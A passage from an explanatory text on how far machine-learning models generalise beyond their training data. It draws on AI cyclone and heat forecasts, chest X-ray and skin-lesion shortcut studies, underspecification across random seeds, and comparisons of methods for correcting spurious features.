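Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean did much less harm. The networks still predicted that every tested storm in that ocean would intensify, and in the western Pacific they matched the full-data networks on 3 of 13 storms. They had evidently learned something from strong cyclones elsewhere. Examples of low pressure alone were not enough, because the data without any strong tropical cyclones still included many equally low pressures in mid-latitude storms. Those storms get their energy differently, and their wind and pressure are less closely related.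 An engineer checking the global range of pressures would therefore have found nothing new about a Category 5 cyclone, just as the engineer in the previous section found nothing new about a truck in fog.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because newer models take much more computing power to train. They expected the newer models, which learn in much the same way, to have the same limitation, but did not test them.

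### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

AI forecasts of hurricanes have nevertheless become very good. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and its operations chief, Dan Brown, counts Google DeepMind's among the best for both path and strength, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, published by eNCA, 2026). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's cyclone model had an average error of 230 km in its five-day position forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024, against 370 km for the leading physics-based global system. It also predicted wind speed better than a physics-based model built specially for hurricanes. Overall, its three-day forecasts were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

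Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, came ashore near Destin, Florida, in October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first predicted it in southeastern Louisiana.

These successes are compatible with the cyclone experiment. Isaias was a Category 2 storm at landfall, and storms of that strength are common in the training data. DeepMind's researchers also added cyclone data instead of removing it, training their model on global weather data together with the positions, wind speeds and sizes of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Alet and colleagues credit this combination with overcoming the scarcity of extreme events. Adding the cyclone observations also helped because the global data are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds,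 so models trained on them alone produce storms that are too weak.

That weakness persists in models without the extra data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with a physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. The best AI model forecast storm location better than the ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds. Such errors would barely change a global score because, as Chalumeau and colleagues note, cyclones occupy about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If the error were the same everywhere and then tripled inside cyclones, the global average error would rise by only 1 percent.

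Human forecasters still decide how much weight to give each model. Brown told AFP that an individual model can "wildly flip" its predicted path or strength from one run to the next. Combining models helps because they tend to make different errors. When Alet and colleagues added their model to a weighted average of the Hurricane Center's existing models, the average's path forecasts improved by about 28 percent. Lohn hoped for the same benefit from combining components whose failures are partly independent.

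### Record-breaking heat and rain

Weather that breaks a local record can be used to test a model beyond its training data for that place without retraining it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that a leading physics-based model still beat the AI models on such weather. The AI models' errors also grew as records were broken by wider margins. This appears to measure directly how performance falls with distance from the training data.

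*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) explains why larger errors on larger records may not show a failure to extrapolate. The AI models in that comparison gave a single forecast each, and a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The average is 39 °C, so a perfect forecast of the average never predicts a record. On the days when the record is broken, the forecast is always 3 °C too low. Larger records produce larger errors in the same way, whether or not the network can extrapolate.

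Ensembles allow a fairer test because they can give a record some probability even when their average lies below it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the leading physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a DeepMind model, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

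Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records using data up to 2021, the last year in WeatherNext 2's training data, and measured the margin by which the weather of 2022 exceeded them. For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted large records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank with larger margins and longer forecasts. When they repeated a comparison of single-forecast models, changing the dataset they treated as the truth could reverse the ranking. It is therefore too strong to claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes, at least for temperature.

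An event that breaks a local record may also resemble events from elsewhere in a network's training data. In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai. The training data of three AI models contained no value above 33 mm for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the models predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while the third predicted less than 33 mm. Many comparable or heavier storms of the same type had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere during the training period. The researchers concluded that the two successful models had learned from those storms, and found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain around Dubai. This evidence is less direct than that of the cyclone experiment, because the researchers did not retrain the models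 from scratch without the distant storms, which would have taken too much computation.

In both studies by Sun and colleagues, a network's success depended on whether its training data included a storm, from any part of the world, with similar physics and strength. The amount by which the new storm exceeded the local record was a poor predictor of success.

### Accuracy on the line

Engineers usually choose among candidate models by picking the one with the highest held-out accuracy. That choice remains a good one in a new setting if the models keep roughly the same order there, even if all of them get worse. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that, across many models, held-out accuracy was strongly correlated with accuracy on data from another distribution. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models fall close to a straight line when the two accuracies are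 plotted on a suitable scale.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define the pattern as follows. For some number a and some small ε, every model f in the group satisfies

| Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f)) | ≤ ε.

Here acc_ID is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID), and acc_OOD is accuracy on the outside data. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is the probit function. The probit function turns accuracies of 50, 84 and 97.7 percent into 0, 1 and 2. It stretches the scale near 100 percent, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The pattern is positive when a is positive.

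Suppose a = 2 and the fit is exact, so that the probit of a model's accuracy halves on the outside data. A model with 84 percent held-out accuracy has a probit of 1, which falls to 0.5, or 69 percent accuracy. A model with 97.7 percent held-out accuracy falls to 84 percent. Each loses about 14 or 15 points, and their ranking stays the same. The line therefore helps with choosing a model, but the drop in accuracy may put every candidate outside its envelope.

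Some researchers concluded that spurious features must rarely matter much in practice if models that are more accurate on held-out data are nearly always more accurate on outside data too. They reasoned that relying on spurious features should raise a model's accuracy on held-out data and lower it elsewhere.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen and colleagues object that the outside data mix different kinds of examples, and that a strong positive pattern overall can hide a negative one in most of the data. Suppose model A has higher held-out accuracy than model B. On 77 percent of the outside images, A gets 60 percent right and B gets 62 percent. On the other 23 percent, A gets 95 percent right and B gets 70 percent. A then scores higher overall, at about 68 percent to B's 64 percent, even though it is less accurate on more than three-quarters of the images.

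To look for such subsets, the researchers devised a method called OODSelect. It starts with a table Z that has a row for each model and a column for each outside example, where Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i classifies example j correctly and 0 otherwise. Each example also gets a weight sⱼ, equal to 1 if it belongs to the subset and 0 if not. The accuracy of model i on the subset is then

accₛ(i) = Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

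The aim is to find the subset of a given size S for which this accuracy has the lowest possible correlation, across models, with held-out accuracy. (The researchers apply the probit to both accuracies first.) There are far too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect lets each weight take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent, the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains a network, to minimise

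corr(acc_ID, accₛ) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and λ sets how heavily. Nothing in the objective refers to what the images show.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution. Across the models, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the outside X-rays, or 77 percent, the correlation was −0.60. The detailed results in the paper's appendix give a weaker negative correlation of −0.46 for a subset of that size, and correlations below −0.9 for most subsets of between 750 and 45,000 images. A hospital that picked the model with the best held-out accuracy would probably get good average accuracy on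 the outside X-rays, but it would tend to get one of the worse models for most of them.

The researchers chose the subset to give this result, and with 71,433 images to choose from, an optimiser can find a subset that fits the accidental successes and failures of particular models. To guard against this, they used 60 percent of the models to select the images and 20 percent to choose among versions of the selection. They measured the reported correlation on the remaining 20 percent, and it was still negative. When they selected images with some families of network and tested with different families, the effect became weaker but did not disappear.

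They also tried other ways of choosing images. Random subsets of 55,000 had a correlation of 0.84, so reducing the number of images does not reverse the pattern. To check that OODSelect was not just collecting difficult images, they took the images that the models misclassified most often. The hardest 1,000 gave a correlation of zero, the hardest 7,500 gave −0.44 and the hardest 55,000 gave 0.84. Difficulty can therefore produce a moderate negative correlation in small subsets, but it cannot explain the negative correlation in the large subset. Choosing the outside images farthest from the training data, as measured in another network's features, usually gave positive correlations.

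These controls make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the particular models. They do not show that the pattern would hold in new X-rays from the same institution, because the selection and the final measurement used the same images. There is also some doubt about the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to spurious features, but wrong labels could contribute, since a model that reads X-rays well will disagree with a wrong label more often than a poor model does. The test with the hardest images only partly addresses this possibility.

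The size of the affected subset varies a good deal. Salaudeen and colleagues found a clearly negative correlation on 25,000 of 52,823 online comments, but on only 250 of 3,929 sketches. In the conference abstract, they accordingly claim only that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of pooling different examples.

The researchers also tested general-purpose models that handle both images and text, without training them on these tasks. On the selected X-rays, the correlation for these models was 0.94. The researchers do not take this as evidence of robustness. Both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, which had not been trained on either hospital group for this task. Alternatively, the public images may have been in their training data.

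The affected patients are hard to identify from the hospital records. "No finding" was the correct answer for 39 percent of the selected X-rays and 38 percent of the whole outside set. One category of disease of the lining around the lungs was somewhat more common in the selection, at 68 percent against 61 percent, and sex and race differed slightly. Nobody had recorded most of what distinguishes the 55,000 X-rays from the rest.

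## Why training leaves envelopes narrow: shortcuts and underspecification

Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the better models in their X-ray experiment did worse on most outside patients because they relied on spurious features. These features predict the answer in the training data but not in some conditions of use, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for relying on them. Training also leaves much of a network's behaviour to chance, because the same procedure can produce many networks that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. Either problem can narrow an operating envelope, but the two have different causes and need different remedies.

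### Why networks learn spurious features

Training reduces the average loss, and any feature that helps predict the answer can reduce it. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose doctors often mark the skin beside worrying moles with a surgical pen, so ink appears in 60 percent of the training photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and in 10 percent of the photographs of harmless moles. Suppose also that half of the ambiguous-looking moles are melanomas. A network that ignores the ink can only guess at the ambiguous moles, so it gets half of them wrong. A network that reports melanoma whenever an ambiguous mole has ink beside it misses 40 percent of the melanomas among them and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the harmless ones, so it gets only 25 percent wrong.

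Training therefore favours the network that uses the ink, and a held-out test does too, because its photographs contain the same ink. But if a clinic marks every mole before photographing it, this network will classify every ambiguous mole as melanoma.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features but passes held-out tests. Geirhos and colleagues discussed shortcut learning in 2020. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues pointed out that many models may do well on held-out data while only some match the solution the engineers intended. Seemingly arbitrary parts of the training procedure can make some of these models easier to learn than others.

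Simpler solutions seem to be easier to learn. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to decide whether a small red square in a synthetic image was dark or bright. In 98 percent of the training images, the brightness of the background also revealed the answer. The network scored 97.5 percent on validation images, which engineers hold back for choosing between versions of a model and which had the same bias. On test images whose backgrounds were unrelated to the answer, it scored 51.1 percent, about the same as guessing.

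The network had evidently learned to classify the background. A rule based on the square would have been more accurate even on the biased images, so the data did not force the network to take the shortcut. The network also classified every training image correctly, including the 16 exceptions where the background matched the wrong class, probably by memorising them.

### Ink marks beside moles

Winkler and colleagues measured the effect of real ink in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They tested a network that had European approval as a medical device and whose training data included more than 120,000 images of skin growths. They photographed 130 moles with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, and then cropped the images to remove the marks. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

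| Images | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

When harmless moles were marked with ink, the share that the network correctly cleared fell from 84.1 to 45.8 percent. Since the moles were the same, differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. It is less certain why the network associated ink with melanoma, but Winkler and colleagues suggest that marks may have been more common around the melanomas in the training images. The network did better on the cropped images than on the ones without ink, so something else around the moles, or their size in the picture, may also have caused errors.

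D'Amour and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they call a structural failure. The doctor who drew the mark may have known something that the photograph does not show, such as how the mole had changed. If so, the mark contains information that the network cannot get from the mole, and the most accurate possible model of the training data has to use it. But the network is supposed to help the doctor decide whether a mole is suspicious, so in use the photograph may be taken before the doctor has drawn a mark.

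### Recognising the hospital

A network can also use a shortcut that is invisible to the people who collected the data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for testing. The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2 percent of the NIH ones and 1.0 percent of the Indiana ones. Mount Sinai's rate was high partly because many of its patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and partly because its labels counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

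The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A network trained on data from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

The combined score can be higher than both separate scores because it also compares patients from different hospitals. About 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. Call these shares a and b. A rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the higher score is right when the pneumonia case comes from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray from the NIH. When both come from the same hospital, the scores tie, which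 counts as half. The AUC of this rule is therefore

ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and measured 0.861.

The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the left or right side of the body. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

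Training on images from a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid such shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

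They also tested whether unequal pneumonia rates make a network more likely to use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5 percent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on both combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
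| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as in the internal test. As the difference between the rates grew, its internal score rose but its Indiana score did not. It is less clear whether the unequal rates made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap.

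In the main experiment, the network trained on all the data from both institutions scored 0.815 in Indiana, while those trained on data from only one scored 0.725 and 0.756. Combining the data may therefore have improved performance in Indiana, even though the shortcut made the internal score of 0.931 far too optimistic.

### Animals and their backgrounds

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera usually stays in one place, so its photographs show the same background. If a camera beside a water hole records mostly deer, a network trained on its photographs can learn to associate that water hole with deer.

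Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, collected images from twenty camera traps, trained networks on images from a few locations and tested them on images from other locations. The networks generalised poorly, especially when they had to name the species and not just find the animal. Testing on held-out images from the training cameras could not have revealed this, because the backgrounds would have been the same. Lighting also differs between locations, so background may not be the only cause of the drop.

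In a later paper, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy in a new region sometimes "falls off catastrophically". They attribute this to both unfamiliar backgrounds and species missing from the training data. They propose using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier with a smaller set of labelled images from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) tests a new model on the twenty-camera dataset and on images from the Serengeti, both cropped around the animals. Cropping removes much of the background, but the images still differ in other ways, such as poor lighting at night and motion blur.

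### Many networks with the same score

A network may also do badly in new conditions when the training data don't reward any spurious feature over the right one. D'Amour and colleagues trace such failures to underspecification. Let F be the set of all functions that a network could compute with different parameters, and let R(f) be the expected loss of f on the training distribution. For some small ε, the near-equal models are

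F\* = { f ∈ F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest loss that any function in F achieves. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F\*. This is harmless if they all behave alike in the conditions of use, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they do.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so data from this period determine only that difference. For example, β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 1.5 percent of the population is infected with the first pair of values and about 48 percent with the second. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, and which one a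 computer finds depends on the value of D where it starts its search.

Neural networks have far more unknowns. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters, about 64 for every X-ray in the combined training set. Before training starts, a program sets some or all of the parameters at random and usually shuffles the training examples. Both steps depend on the random seed, a number that initialises the computer's random number generator. From each starting point, training follows a different path towards a low loss and may end at a different member of F\*. Training uses only errors on the training distribution, so it cannot favour the member that also works in fog or on another hospital's scans.

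D'Amour and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. Two such networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable errors on the training distribution. Yet for either network, there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. That shift is a worst case, chosen with full knowledge of the target network, so the researchers also tested ordinary networks under more realistic changes.

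### Stress tests across random seeds

They trained the same network several times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then compared the networks on stress tests, which measure behaviour that a held-out test does not.

They describe three kinds of test. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and compares performance across the groups. A shifted test measures average performance on a different distribution, such as images with artificial snow. A contrastive test changes individual inputs and checks how each output changes. The ink experiment was contrastive, since the same moles appeared with and without marks. Contrastive tests can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. All three require someone to choose a feature or a change to test.

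For one set of shifted tests, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet, each with different random starting values for the new parameters. They tested all the copies on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged images from ImageNet's validation set, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the highest level of damage.

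| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, sampling noise would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points, so the copies did differ in how they handled pixelation. The copies also disagreed more often on unfamiliar images, with two copies giving different answers for 16 percent of the ordinary ImageNet images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. Some of this increase is due to the choice of objects, since they disagreed on 24.5 percent of the ordinary images that show the same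 kinds of object as ObjectNet.

The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC varied more across copies on these images than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

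The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the network varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The variation for the fourth was harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.03), but testing four types makes one such result more likely to occur by chance, and D'Amour and colleagues call it exploratory.

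Different seeds can also produce different shortcuts. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to a matching sentence about a man or to one about a woman. The correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others. The training data had made the stereotype available as a shortcut, but how much each version relied on it depended on the seed.

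### Telling the two causes apart

If using a spurious feature improves accuracy on the training data, as it may have with the ink, every accurate network should learn it, and retraining with new seeds will reproduce the defect. If networks can fit the data equally well using different features, new seeds will tend to produce different defects. Engineers can therefore retrain a network several times and compare the copies on a stress test.

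By this comparison, the seed accounts for only a small part of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-C. On pixelated images, the average accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by 56 points, while the standard deviation across the 50 copies was 2.4 points. Choosing the best copy would have recovered only a few points, and the rest of the loss was common to all 50.

All the copies may share a defect that the data did not make unavoidable. The network that classified backgrounds instead of red squares, for example, had a better rule available. If training generally favors simple features, retraining would probably produce the same shortcut each time, but Delzer and Bender did not test this, since they trained only one network on each version of their data. Changing the seed also explores only a small part of F\*, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator. Small differences between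 copies are therefore only weak evidence against underspecification, though large differences are good evidence for it.

The two problems need different remedies. If ink helps predict the diagnosis, a network that ignores it will score worse on the held-out test, and engineers have to accept the lower score or collect photographs taken before anyone has marked the skin. With underspecification, F\* may already contain a better model with the same held-out score, and the engineers need a way to find it.

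One way to reduce underspecification is to add knowledge that the data do not supply. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Doctors expect that, all else equal, a more advanced stage never improves a patient's chances. Two types of model trained on the same data violated this expectation in different ways. The team then asked doctors which features should have an effect in only one direction, and built the answers into the training of a model made of decision trees. This model followed the doctors' expectations without losing accuracy. The same approach is harder to apply to images, because no doctor can say in which direction a given pixel should affect the diagnosis.

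### Why held-out scores cannot choose the wider envelope

For damaged images, picking the ResNet-50 or BiT copy with the best held-out score would have been little better than choosing at random. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between accuracy on ordinary and damaged images, and none was clearly different from zero. On ObjectNet, the correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT. They also found that, among 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, performance on British people outside the training data was almost unrelated to performance on people of other backgrounds, with a correlation of 0.135.

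These results are compatible with "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models with better held-out accuracy also do better on data from other distributions. That pattern appears when researchers compare models whose held-out accuracies differ widely. Nearly all the ResNet-50 copies had held-out accuracies within a quarter of a percentage point of the average, so those accuracies could hardly be used to predict which copies would do better on other distributions.

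In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue that held-out performance cannot identify the best model for new conditions without further assumptions. If two networks give the same answer for every image from the training distribution but different answers for a truck in fog, they will score identically on any held-out test from that distribution, however large. Choosing between them requires other information, such as labelled images of trucks in fog or expert knowledge. A later section explains the related proof that pooled data cannot identify which features are spurious.

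No single assumption works for every task. In an example from Teney and colleagues, photographs usually show birds in nature and cars in cities, so a network can label most of them correctly by recognising either the object or the background. To label a bird in a street, it has to rely on shape, and an engineer could build in a preference for shape. But prioritising colour or texture can make more sense for recognising traffic signs or outlining tissue in medical images.

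They define the degree of underspecification as the fraction of a network's possible models that fit the training and validation data well but make different predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. Their formula requires any two of these models to disagree on nearly every such input. Taken literally, this is too strict for yes-or-no questions, because at least two of any three models must give the same answer on each input. The definition is more useful for describing what to look for than for calculating a quantity.

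To find such models, they train several networks at once and penalise any two that respond to the same changes in an image. For networks f and g, the penalty is

cos²(∇f(x), ∇g(x)),

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output of f responds to each pixel of image x. The penalty is zero when the two lists are at right angles. A second penalty discourages the networks from relying on pixel patterns that do not occur in natural images. In a task that involved answering questions about pictures, this produced three networks that gave the same answers on most training and validation images but relied on different parts of them. The method gives engineers a more varied set of candidates than new seeds alone would, but they still need outside information to choose between them.

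### Correcting a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting a known shortcut, under deliberately difficult conditions. For four of their five image collections, they made versions with 800 training images and 200 validation images, in which a spurious feature nearly always agreed with the right answer in at least one class. The rarest combinations of answer and spurious feature had eight training images and two validation images each.

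Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high loss. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC estimate a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes the component of the features along that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

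The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), alters images slightly so that the network's answer changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The network therefore trains on more examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The table shows percent accuracy on new images, averaged with each group weighted equally. For the first four rows, the spurious feature agreed with the answer in 98 percent of the images in both classes.

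| Task and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
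| The same, tint misleading in one class only | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles, their size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Most of the corrections helped, some of them a great deal. CFKD had the best average in six of the nine versions that Delzer and Bender tested. But even after the best correction, performance could remain poor in the worst group. For the smiling faces in the table, CFKD raised accuracy in that group from 7.3 to only 51.2 percent.

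The comparison somewhat favours CFKD. Its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. DFR had to reuse training images that the network had often memorised, although its developers recommend fresh ones. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight. Earlier studies with hundreds of examples in the rare groups also had good results with DFR and Group DRO.

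Scarce data made it difficult even to tell which correction had worked. With two validation images in a rare group, measured accuracy for that group can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. If there are two such groups and a network is right 40 percent of the time in each, it will classify all four images correctly with probability 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent. If engineers try 100 settings that each produce such a network, with independent results, the chance that at least one scores 100 percent on both rare groups is more than 90 percent.

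Delzer and Bender found that validation scores consistently overstated test performance and sometimes led them to choose the wrong setting. In one version of the hair-colour task, the validation score was highest when P-ClArC corrected the network's first layer, but the test score was highest when it corrected the sixth.

All the methods except CFKD also require someone to label which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels with SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which parts of them influenced the network's answer. Even after much adjustment and manual sorting, it gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. For the smiling faces, it assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels for the follicles, accuracy fell to 68.8 percent, below that of the uncorrected network.

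SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by a feature that Delzer and Bender had not planned to study. It grouped some of the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of the picture and happened to appear in only one class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of by sex. The researchers had no labels for either feature, so they could not measure how much it affected the network.

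## Variables that matter without the engineers knowing it

The black bar in Delzer and Bender's tissue images was easy to see, but nobody had treated it as a variable or recorded which images had one. Engineers can also miss performance-relevant variables in other ways, some of which are much harder to correct.

### Grades of ignorance

For the engineers of a pedestrian detector, the possibilities look roughly like this:

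| What the engineers know | Example | What they must do to measure its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Known and recorded | Time of day, logged with every test image | Compare scores by day and by night |
| Known but unrecorded | Water on the lens, which everyone agrees could matter | Go back and label the images, if the water is visible in them |
| Recorded but unsuspected | The camera's software version, stored in every file | Think of comparing the versions |
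| Never conceived of, or imperceptible | A flicker in street lamps, too fast for people to see | Discover that the variable exists |

The scheme resembles one by the philosopher Ann Kerwin, which Smithson's *How can we know unknown unknowns?* presents as a table of known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. Kerwin's categories concern what people know about their own knowledge. Engineers also need to ask whether a variable is in their data, because they can check a recorded variable in an afternoon once someone suspects it. Welsh points out in *What do you know?* that an unknown unknown becomes a known unknown as soon as anyone thinks of an example, so the last row of such a table can only contain examples that somebody has already found or imagined.

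Sometimes engineers notice the effect of a variable before they know what the variable is. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a detector that identifies a traffic sign in one video frame and misses it in the next. The engineers can see that something changed between the frames, but they may not know which factors affect the detector.

The opposite error is to guard against a variable that has no effect. A manufacturer that bars its detector from foggy roads because people see badly in fog may be ruling out conditions the detector handles well. The time it spent testing for fog could also have gone to something else.

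### What an omission costs

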